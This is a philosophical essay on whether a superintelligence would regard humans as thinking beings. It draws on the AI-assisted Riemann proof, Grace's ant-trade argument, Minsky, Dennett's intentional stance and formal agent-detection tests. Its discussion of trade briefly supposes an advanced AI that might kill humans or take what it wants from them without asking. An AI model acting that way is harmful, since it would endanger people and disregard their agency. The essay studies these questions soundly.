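A large enough difference in degree may also have the effects of a difference in kind. If a plan has 100 steps, each with a probability *p* of error, and any error ruins it, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^100. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of twenty would succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time, while a machine that errs once in a hundred million steps would succeed 99.9999 per cent of the time. The machine could carry out plans that are hopeless for the person, even though the person is capable of every step. A system expert in every science could likewise notice connections that no single specialist would see.

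These advantages could decide who has power over whom. A medieval lord who knew nothing about gunpowder would not have understood how his enemies were breaking his walls, and he would probably have lost his castle. But someone could have taught him the recipe in an afternoon, and his ability to learn it would be better evidence of whether he could think than his defeat.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

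A recent event in mathematics tests some of this. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. In one form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a certain smooth formula by not much more than the square root of *x*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

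The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not a weaker statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. These programs can check a proof without understanding the argument, because they only have to confirm that each step follows logically from the one before, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains.

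On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 76,000-line version also passed every check. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, with no days off, reading it would take less than a month, compared with about sixteen years for the original.

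Reading every line of the Riemann proof would not amount to understanding it, however. In the opening paragraphs of an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch observes that nobody could memorise all the recorded data on the motions of the planets, yet many astrophysicists understand those motions as fully as anyone does. They can do so because they have the right concepts and theories, and one fairly simple theory covers an endless number of facts. By that standard, understanding the proof would mean having the few ideas that make the rest of it unsurprising.

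People do not have them yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for the moment we don't even know why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page second draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians have traditionally been able to grasp and share proofs. A person can in principle check such a proof without trusting anybody, but with the Lean proof almost everyone is trusting a program.

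This seems to support the insect view. A machine has produced something true and important, and people accept it for reasons that have little to do with its content. Conitzer's ants were in a similar position when humans protected them in ways the ants had no concepts for. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

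The details are less favourable to it. The proof's original length is weak evidence of its difficulty, because Alpöge made no attempt to keep it short. He first said that a version in ordinary prose ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted that this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The Lean version then shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

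Alpöge could also follow the parts that astonished him. He had steered the work towards a setting similar to a simpler case, and Claude suggested applying a known operation, the theta lift, many times. For a sum over prime powers up to *X*, it proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, but then asked what else the number could have been. People react this way to an idea they would not have had but can recognise as right. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, adds that Claude seems to have used only existing kinds of mathematics. He compares its approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any human could. If he is right, the gap between Claude and human mathematicians here is mostly one of degree.

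People also asked the question, built the language used to check the answer, and immediately began looking for the reasons behind it. None of these has a counterpart among ants. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk on the proof. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to put more effort into digesting results, until each has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

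On balance, the episode favours the threshold view only moderately. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, so it probably works with human concepts, and its proof is a poor test of whether there are concepts we could never acquire. AI systems also helped to shorten the proof and write the guide. Deutsch would count them as tools that extend our minds, like Einstein's pencil. But Einstein understood what he wrote down, and nobody can yet claim to understand this proof. If mathematicians still can't explain it to one another in twenty years, even with every aid, Deutsch's position will look much weaker. They would still know what the theorem says and why they trust the checkers, while ants have no comparable knowledge of anything humans do for them.

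### Why people do not trade with ants

Conversation may be a second threshold, and it does not depend on whether our understanding has limits. Katja Grace (2023), who works on the future of AI, came to this idea by considering whether an advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us. She mostly disagrees with the common objection that we don't trade with ants because they have nothing we want, and we could simply take it if they did.

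Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, looking for smoke inside walls, and carrying glue to a crack. Farmers have used them to chase pests off crops since about the year 400. We can't get most of this work by force, because killing ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Foraging ants normally collect more than they eat, so she raises the daily wage to $5. She estimates their output from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that spends three weeks on a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. If so, the colony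 could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Floor cleaning is also among the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage over people.

Grace says her figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the result. The reason we don't hire ants is that we can't tell them what we want or make them understand that we would pay for it. Grace allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, as well as the memory and lasting identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. None of these obstacles would exist between us and an AI, since AI systems can already talk to us.

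Grace argues that trade needs very few shared concepts, in reply to the objection that a superintelligence might find us as impossible to talk to as we find ants because most of its concepts would mean nothing to us. If all we could tell the ants in a kitchen was that we would put honey in the garden if they left and kill them if they stayed, both sides would still gain. Grace's point also makes Conitzer's concept gap much less of an obstacle, at least to dealings between the two sides, just as people can buy medicines without knowing any chemistry.

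She concedes that although ants can do many things we can't, there may come a time when AI systems can do everything better than we can. We would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She expects that we might keep some niche uses for a while, and points out that even a creature without skills can make itself worth dealing with by moving out of the way when asked. Whether a superintelligence would ask concerns how it would treat us. Her explanation of why ants are different matters more for how it would see us, and it still holds after the concession, because we could discuss a trade even if we had nothing to offer.

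### Minsky on talking to aliens

Grace's argument relies on AI systems that speak human languages because people trained them on human writing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could talk even to minds with no connection to ours. He gave two reasons to expect aliens to think like us despite their different origins.

The first, which Minsky called economics, is that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. To use them well, it has to represent objects, causes and goals with symbols of some kind, and remember the procedures that worked. He thought any intelligence would need to break hard problems into subgoals, describe things by their parts and relations, remember similar problems, and organise its work before filling in the details.

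He then asked whether these methods were only an arbitrary few among a huge number that nobody has thought of. His answer was the principle of sparseness, which says that some ideas are so much simpler than anything else of their kind that every evolving intelligence will eventually come across them. His examples were ideas about arithmetic, causal reasoning and economics. He supported the principle with an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow ran a few thousand of the simplest possible Turing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their data or went round in circles. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, a form of counting. An alien that searched through simple processes would therefore probably find counting before any rival to it.

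The experiment covered only very small machines, so it supports the principle best for very simple ideas. Two minds could agree about arithmetic and have nothing else worth discussing in common. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the essay, also recounts an argument that aliens are unlikely to be too advanced to understand us, because evolution begins with simple changes and stops when it has a solution. That argument does not apply well to a superintelligence, because its designers might keep improving it long after it had solved every problem it would have faced under evolution.

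The point about limited resources applies better to a superintelligence. However powerful it was, it would have finite energy and time, and so a reason to set subgoals and make plans. It would then have the concepts of a goal and a plan, and could use them to recognise the planning that humans often do. Minsky's argument is therefore relevant to our question even if the conversation never takes place.

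### What a conversation would show

Conversing with a creature takes more than getting it to respond to a signal. Beekeepers calm bees with smoke, which involves no agreement from the bees. Even Grace's bargain with the ants in the kitchen might need only training, since a colony that found honey every time it moved outdoors might learn to go there. Suppose instead that a tenant agrees on Monday to leave by Friday in return for a payment, and on Wednesday asks for two more days because the van has broken down. The tenant has remembered a commitment, noticed a change, and given the other side a reason to revise the deal. A superintelligence negotiating with the tenant would need to keep track of what the tenant wanted, believed and had promised, so in practice it would be modelling a thinking being, even if it didn't use that term.

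Language models have weakened Descartes's language test, so a superintelligence might suspect that humans, like chatbots, only repeat what they have heard. It could find evidence against this in history, since humans began with no human writing to learn from and went on to develop languages, sciences and legal systems. That evidence is about the species and doesn't show how much any one person merely repeats.

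A superintelligent AI could test whether an individual human can think by teaching them an idea new to humans, then setting a problem that required applying it in a way the lesson had not mentioned. It could also give someone a good argument against one of their plans, followed by a bad one that sounded just as impressive, and see whether only the good one changed their mind. Humans would do unevenly on such tests, but most would pass some of them, while an ant could not attempt any.

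A good result would not show that we feel anything, since a system without experiences might do equally well. It also would not rule out a level of thought above ours. An adult can have a real conversation with a four-year-old about dinosaurs without using most of what the adult knows about evolution, and the adult does not conclude that the child runs on instinct. The child will grow up, whereas some kinds of thought may always be beyond humans. But the adult judges the child by what the child says and asks now.

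All this assumes that the superintelligence would talk to us and listen to the answers. Researchers discovered how much chimpanzees and parrots can learn only after spending years trying to teach them. A system that could get everything it wanted from us without asking would have much less reason to make that effort, and it could keep underrating us as long as its predictions of our behavior were good enough for its purposes.

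## The view that it would find both machinery and thought in us

On one view, people are physical machines that also act on beliefs and reasons, so finding the machinery does not show that the reasons are an illusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that an observer who could predict everything people do from the positions of their atoms, and who therefore might never form the idea that they think, would still be missing something.

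### Three ways to predict something

Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on a hot burner, and the French mathematician Laplace imagined doing it for the whole universe. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the system's physical make-up and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

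Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given both. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go for the cheese, even without knowing anything about its brain or training. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did better to look for the best move and assume the computer would play it.

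Predictions made from the intentional stance are seldom exact, but they can cover long chains of events. Dennett asks what would happen if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has ever happened, anybody can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet, that reporters would write about it, and that newspaper readers would send in letters about the editorials. Dennett thinks that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict that chain of events. He defines a believer as any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance, with no further requirement.

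### Nozick's Martians

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, according to Dennett. Suppose that beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and that we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. An engineer might say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, but she doesn't need to, since she knows how it works. The Martians look at Wall Street and see only particles. They can calculate, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without ever using the idea of a belief. If we count as believers only because the intentional stance works, and the Martians have no use for it, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on the limits of whoever is watching.

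This is a better case for the insect view than the motorway and the anthill, because the Martians have examined us more closely than anyone ever has. Dennett replies that they have still missed a real pattern if they don't see what different actions have in common. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used other words, or if a different broker had placed the order. All these possible calls are orders for 500 shares, which the terms of physics can't describe. Dennett compares Martians who don't see this to someone who knows a particular spark plug thoroughly but doesn't understand the engine, because he doesn't realise that other devices would fit the same socket and do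 the same job.

In a second story, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She calls the caller "dear", repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after an enormous calculation. He has to work out, for example, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so miss another vehicle, whose course he must plot over several hundred metres. As far as he can tell, the human knows none of this, so he can't understand how the human knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

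The human can ignore the junction because the driver will deal with it. If the wine shop is shut, the driver will probably try another, and if the road is closed he will go round. Most of the physical detail the Martian has to calculate doesn't affect where the car ends up, because the driver wants to get home and keeps adjusting to whatever gets in the way.

When Dennett gave the paper in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian would not be surprised, because he could have calculated the human's body along with everything else and so predicted the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but answered that the words would then appear in the Martian's results as if on a Ouija board. The Martian would be baffled that a lump of matter so isolated from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them.

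But he could trace both the sounds in Mrs Gardner's telephone and the later steering of the car back to a state of the caller's brain. He might also notice that this state tended to bring the car home whatever happened on the way. He would then have discovered the caller's intention, even if he called it something else.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes more exactly what the Martians would miss. A picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that the picture shows five black bars, but that nine dots are the wrong colour.

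A shorter message could give the rule and then list the exceptions. The rule might take 100 bits, and each exception takes 10, which is enough to pick out any one dot because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With the nine exceptions, the whole message takes about 190 bits, and the receiver can still rebuild every dot. With *n* wrong dots, the message saves space if 100 + 10*n* is less than 900, so there must be fewer than 80 wrong dots. More efficient codes can save space with more wrong dots, but if half the dots are wrong at random, mentioning the bars no longer shortens the message.

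On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even when observers miss it. People see the bars in a 900-bit image at a glance, but would probably miss them if the same bits arrived as a string of letters and numerals.

Descriptions of people are far shorter when they refer to beliefs and desires. An observer can predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him by supposing that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. To make the same prediction from physics, the observer would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles, and then start again for the next man and the next brick.

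Dennett's clearest example of machinery and thought in the same place is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell goes off. Anyone can predict the grid's whole future by applying this rule. Some groups of cells drift across the grid or destroy others, and out of such groups one could in principle build a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew the grid was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. The grid would be playing chess even though it contained only cells changing according to the rule.

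### What a perfect predictor would lose

If the Martians have unlimited computing power, missing the pattern would not cost them a single prediction. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, grants that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would predict everything that talk of beliefs predicts. He replies that one could draw up the same kind of list for "is a herbivore", and herbivores are perfectly real. (Philosophers have since applied the idea of real patterns well beyond psychology, as Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, describes.)

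Dennett argues that the Martians would lack an explanation. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) illustrates this with a fable about two boxes joined by a copper wire. Whenever scientists press button *a* on one box, a red light flashes on the other, and whenever they press *b*, a green light flashes, without exception in a few billion trials. But the signal in the wire keeps changing, and nothing physical distinguishes the signals that turn on the red light from those that turn on the green. Each box turns out to contain a large store of information about the world. Button *a* makes the first box send a statement that is true according to its store, *b* makes it send a false one, and the second box checks the statement against its own store. The Martians could predict the light for every possible signal and would see a simple regularity in their results, but they could not explain it without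 the idea of a true statement.

A Martian with unlimited computing power might soon solve this problem, though. He could simulate the boxes with every signal, and Wall Street with every possible broker, and sort the cases by their effects. He would then know exactly which differences mattered. He would still have no short account of what the cases in each group had in common, but with unlimited memory he would not need one in practice. So Dennett seems right that the Martian would be missing something, but an observer who cared only about prediction might never notice.

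No machine will be in that position. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even at one operation per atom per step, one second of one person's life would take about 7 × 10⁴² operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as many as the largest supercomputers, would need more than ten million times the age of the universe. A computer a trillion times faster would still need over 200,000 years. A superintelligence would therefore have to predict people by some kind of shortcut. (The chess-playing grid is a different matter. The supercomputer could calculate its next move from the cells in a second or so.)

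The shortcut need not involve beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than talk of beliefs that people will give up such talk, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett thinks this is possible but unlikely. A superintelligence might well find such a pattern, since it could handle descriptions far too long for us. Beliefs would still be a real pattern if it did. In another of Dennett's examples, two people bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees bars with a lot of noise, while Brown has worked out a rule for some of the noise and makes fewer mistakes, but has to do much more calculation. Both get rich, and the bars are still a real pattern even though Brown predicts the dots better.

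### Whether the Martians would see us as believers

Dennett argues that the Martians would be missing something if they did not see us as believers, and he later writes that any beings that fail to discover these patterns are missing something important in the world. This does not show that such beings would discover the patterns. In *True Believers* he allows that the Martians might fail to recognise that we have beliefs, and denies only that they could lack the concept of belief.

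Dennett's reason is that the Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, and he thinks no being can do these things without treating itself as an agent. A Martian who checks a calculation, for example, sees himself as having reached a conclusion and wanting to know whether it is right. Dennett accepts that there might be marvellous, invulnerable entities that never observe, predict or communicate, but he sees no reason to call them intelligent.

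According to Dennett, a Martian has to take the intentional stance towards his fellow beings, as he does towards himself, only if he intends, for instance, to learn what they know. Dennett himself points out that this exposes a flaw in the story of Mrs Gardner. The Martian is competing with a human, so he already credits one human with beliefs and a wish to win, and could hardly fail to see the same in the rest. Dennett suggests fixing the story by having the human learn Martian, which the Martians transmit by X-rays, and enter the contest in disguise.

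A superintelligence that asked a person a question and cared about the answer would have begun to treat that person as having beliefs. One that only watched people might not apply the concept of belief to them, even though it had the concept. Similarly, behaviourist psychologists for decades talked freely about their colleagues' beliefs but declined to attribute any to rats.

A footnote in *Real Patterns* suggests how such an omission might arise. It borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's contrast between a bird that hunts insects one at a time and an anteater that feeds on a whole patch of ants. Dennett suggests that for the anteater, "ant" is a word like "water", which names a substance rather than individuals. A superintelligence that dealt with humans only by the million might likewise forecast traffic and grain prices without ever needing to consider what any one of us believed. Its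 forecasts could all be correct, and it would be mistaken only if it concluded that we had no beliefs.

### How much is up to the observer

Dennett's first account gave the observer a larger role. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Ten years later he discouraged reading his view as observer-relative. He wrote that anyone may take the intentional stance or refuse to, but that whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter.

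The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that the word "stance" spoiled the correction, since it inevitably suggests that we may see minds wherever we please. He proposed a firm rule for when talk of beliefs is legitimate, which he called the unity condition. Suppose that a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover all the facts, so beliefs and desires would add nothing, and the animal fails the condition, as a thermostat does. Another animal gets food by many different movements, in many situations that have no single stimulus in common. The situations are alike only in that each resembles ones where the animal could do something to get food. We could not describe its behaviour as a single pattern without mentioning food-getting, and for Bennett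 this entitles us to say that it wants food.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepted the example but denied that the rule would separate real believers from the rest. One theorist's unifying idea will look to another like an inflated name for a list of separate reflexes. Humans are not perfect cases either, since some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them and never think of the better one. In his view, creatures only approximate, more or less closely, a being that always responds to reasons. He added that we can always, in principle, stop talking about beliefs and use physics instead.

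That answer concedes more than it needs to. A superintelligence might conclude from it that human reasons are just an inflated name for a list of reflexes. But the list for a human would be vastly longer than a description in terms of reasons, and by the test in *Real Patterns*, that difference in length makes the reasons a real pattern. The list for the animal with tentacles has only one entry, so a description in terms of reasons would be no shorter.

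More recently, the philosopher James McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, has attacked the test itself. Any set of data can be described as a pattern plus a remainder in infinitely many ways. McAllister argues that no criterion, including brevity, can separate the patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that do not, so if any of them is real, all are. He also holds that a pattern becomes significant only when an observer picks it out. If he is right, Martians who overlooked our beliefs would have missed one pattern among infinitely many, which does not seem like a serious oversight.

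Dennett's *Real Patterns* contains the beginnings of an answer. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett observes that people have got rich only by selling these patterns to others, never by betting on them. People do bet successfully on one another's beliefs and desires when they arrange to meet for lunch. McAllister could reply that winning bets doesn't prove that a pattern has a structure of its own behind it. But one of his own examples gives Dennett some support. Measurements of the height of the sea contain a bulge at the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation, a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, caused by uneven gravity, and much smaller effects of tides and winds. Detecting the tides gives oceanographers no reason to deny the Earth's rotation, and finding neurons at work in us would give a superintelligence equally little reason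 to conclude that we had no plans.

### What carries over to insects

The same reasoning applies to insects. Dennett writes that the intentional stance works on insects, spiders and even clams. In his example, a clam that believes there is danger about keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. If successful prediction is all it takes to be a believer, these animals are believers too, and a thermostat is also one in a very small way.

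But the stance improves prediction much less in these cases. The rule "shuts when disturbed, opens after a quiet spell" is no longer than a description of the clam's beliefs and predicts its behaviour about as well. No rule that short would have predicted that Mrs Gardner's guests would come to dinner. The brooding goose is somewhere in between, because an observer who assumes she wants the egg will correctly predict her steering, but not that she keeps pulling when the egg is gone. Such comparisons can be made exact, and computer scientists have based a formal test on one, but they measure how much a system resembles a rational agent and do not divide systems into two kinds.

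Dennett improves a thermostat step by step to show how gradually a machine comes to have beliefs. At first, its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about rooms, since the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if told that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also lets it choose its own fuel and look for the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world. A superintelligence that judged by his method would find no such moment between ants and people either, though it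 would find people much further along.

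## The view that the answer depends on the observer

On this view, whether a superintelligence would see us as thinking beings depends not only on facts about us but also on which explanations of us it could construct and how much effort it would take to use them. Dennett described the choice between stances informally. Computer scientists have since turned it into a calculation, which makes the observer's role easier to see.

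### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test for any system that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer watches the system and weighs whether it is a device or an agent. The observer describes a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn right". The observer describes an agent by the goal it pursues, then works out which actions would serve that goal.

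The observer has a collection of device models and a collection of agent models, and each model gives some probability to the behaviour that actually occurred. M_d is the average of these probabilities over the device models, weighted by how plausible the observer found each model beforehand. M_g is the same kind of average over the agent models, with one model for each possible goal. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

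P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A system therefore counts as an agent, whatever it is made of, to the extent that goals predict its behaviour better than mechanical rules do. The program AlphaGo, for example, includes a network that chooses strong moves in the board game Go without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. So if an observer discovered that human behaviour was nothing but neurons reacting to inputs, this would not make us devices in Orseau and colleagues' sense. A falling stone is better described mechanically, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained.

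Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models determine each move from the kind of cell ahead and the direction of the last move. These can combine in 24 ways, with four possible moves for each, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, sets of rules. There are only four agent models, one for each balloon, and they allow for mistakes.

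When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to one. The odds for the agent hypothesis were nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and few sets of simple rules would have led there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although a person watching might have said it wanted to avoid walls. Random movement fitted both hypotheses badly, and the device hypothesis was favoured with a probability of 0.92.

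In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned back for a different one before reaching it. Orseau and colleagues first had the observer use models of agents that could change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) of doing so at step *t*. The observer then favoured the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. When the modelled agents could not change goals, it favoured the device hypothesis for the same path by about a trillion to one. People often change goals, so a superintelligence whose models of us left this out might classify someone who turned back to fetch a wallet as a device rather than an agent.

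*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which attempts similar measurements in more complex settings, points out that Orseau and colleagues used only small grids. Their experiment had only four balloons, so they could list every goal, which nobody can do for humans. The verdict would still depend on the observer's models in any setting, because that dependence comes from the formula.

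### The same walk with two verdicts

The following example uses the paper's formulas but is not one of its experiments. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right, towards one of the four balloons, and each step is the single best move for reaching it.

The agent models do not specify how often the system makes mistakes, so the observer treats every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Ten best moves in a row have a probability of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. The observer gave this balloon a prior probability of 1/4, so it contributes 1/44 to M_g. The other balloons can only add to this, so M_g is at least 1/44. They add almost nothing if they lie in other directions.

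The device model treats the ten steps as one recurring situation and does not specify in advance which of the four moves that situation triggers. Under this model, the first step to the right has a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product is 1/286. P(agent) is then (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

Suppose another observer has visited the factory and knows that one in twenty of the mechanical triangles made there always goes right. This rule predicts all ten steps with certainty, so it raises M_d to about 1/20. P(agent) then falls to about 0.31, and this observer reaches the opposite verdict about the same behaviour.

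Watching the triangle go right for longer would only increase the observers' disagreement. After a hundred steps, P(agent) would be above 0.99 for the original observer and below 0.05 for the one who had visited the factory. Putting a wall in the way would help much more, because a triangle that always goes right would push against it, while one that wanted the balloon would go round. The observers disagree partly because they have seen too little of what the triangle can do. A superintelligence with access to centuries of records of people meeting obstacles would be much better placed to judge humans.

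A superintelligent AI would also know far more than we do about neurons, hormones and habits, so it could build much better models of us as devices. But it would presumably know more about what people want, which would improve its models of us as agents. Its greater knowledge could therefore make it either more or less likely to regard us as thinking beings.

### What unlimited computation would change

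Orseau and colleagues also consider letting the observer use every possible program as a device model, instead of choosing the models by hand. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Some of these programs are general planners, which take any goal and compute what an agent with that goal would do. If the shortest planner is *c* bits long, the observer can redescribe any agent as a device by writing down the planner followed by the goal, which takes only *c* extra bits. M_g can therefore never exceed M_d by more than a factor of about 2^*c*, however long the observer watches.

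This weakens the distinction for an observer with unlimited computing power, because there is a fixed limit to the evidence that something is an agent. But that limit may be very high. With a planner 1,000 bits long, the evidence could still reach odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one.

The contents of the winning device model also matter. An observer might explain a woman's trip to the station with a program that represents the train she wants to catch and searches for a route. The observer may call this program a device, but has still described her as planning. If a superintelligence classed us as devices on these grounds, that would not show that we don't think.

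Penalising computing time makes the distinction matter again, since planners are slow. Orseau and colleagues suggest a version of the test that gives device models less weight if they take a long time to run. The penalty does not apply to the agent models' planning, though, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice, which would reduce the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. A system's behaviour does not determine how large this correction should be.

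They add that the weights could reflect the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge. Even a superintelligence would have such limits, since it could not simulate people atom by atom. But it could run mechanical models of us that are far too slow for us to use, so it would have less need to think about our goals.

### Goals for everything

A more general difficulty is that an observer can find a goal for anything. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and its technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo ask which combinations of goal and belief would make a system's behaviour the best possible. They prove that every system has at least one such combination. If the system is deterministic, there is even a combination for which its actual behaviour is the only best behaviour. For example, an observer can treat a wind-up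 toy as perfectly rational by supposing it believes that doing anything else would permanently end its chance of success.

McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' test, since it means that agents do not form a special class of behaviours. But they doubt that such contrived beliefs would often help explain a real system, and admit that their theory cannot yet identify which explanations are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory and reasoning. In Orseau and colleagues' test, attributing the strange belief to the toy would bring little advantage, because stating the belief requires listing everything the toy does, which takes at least as long as describing the toy as a device. So the theorem seems to rule out a sharp boundary between agents and everything else, but not a comparison of how well the two kinds of description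 work.

An observer who correctly identifies a system as an agent may still be unable to tell what it believes. In an example from the same work, a system needs to succeed only once. It has taken a step that succeeds nine times out of ten, but it cannot tell whether the step worked. If the step worked, action A would bring a second success. If the step failed, only action B would bring a first. The system should always choose B, since a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who saw it choose B could conclude that it believed the step had failed, but it might equally believe that the step had probably worked and be guarding against failure.

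### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from a common definition of agency, which requires a system to have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its experience in light of that goal. They argue that whether the system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

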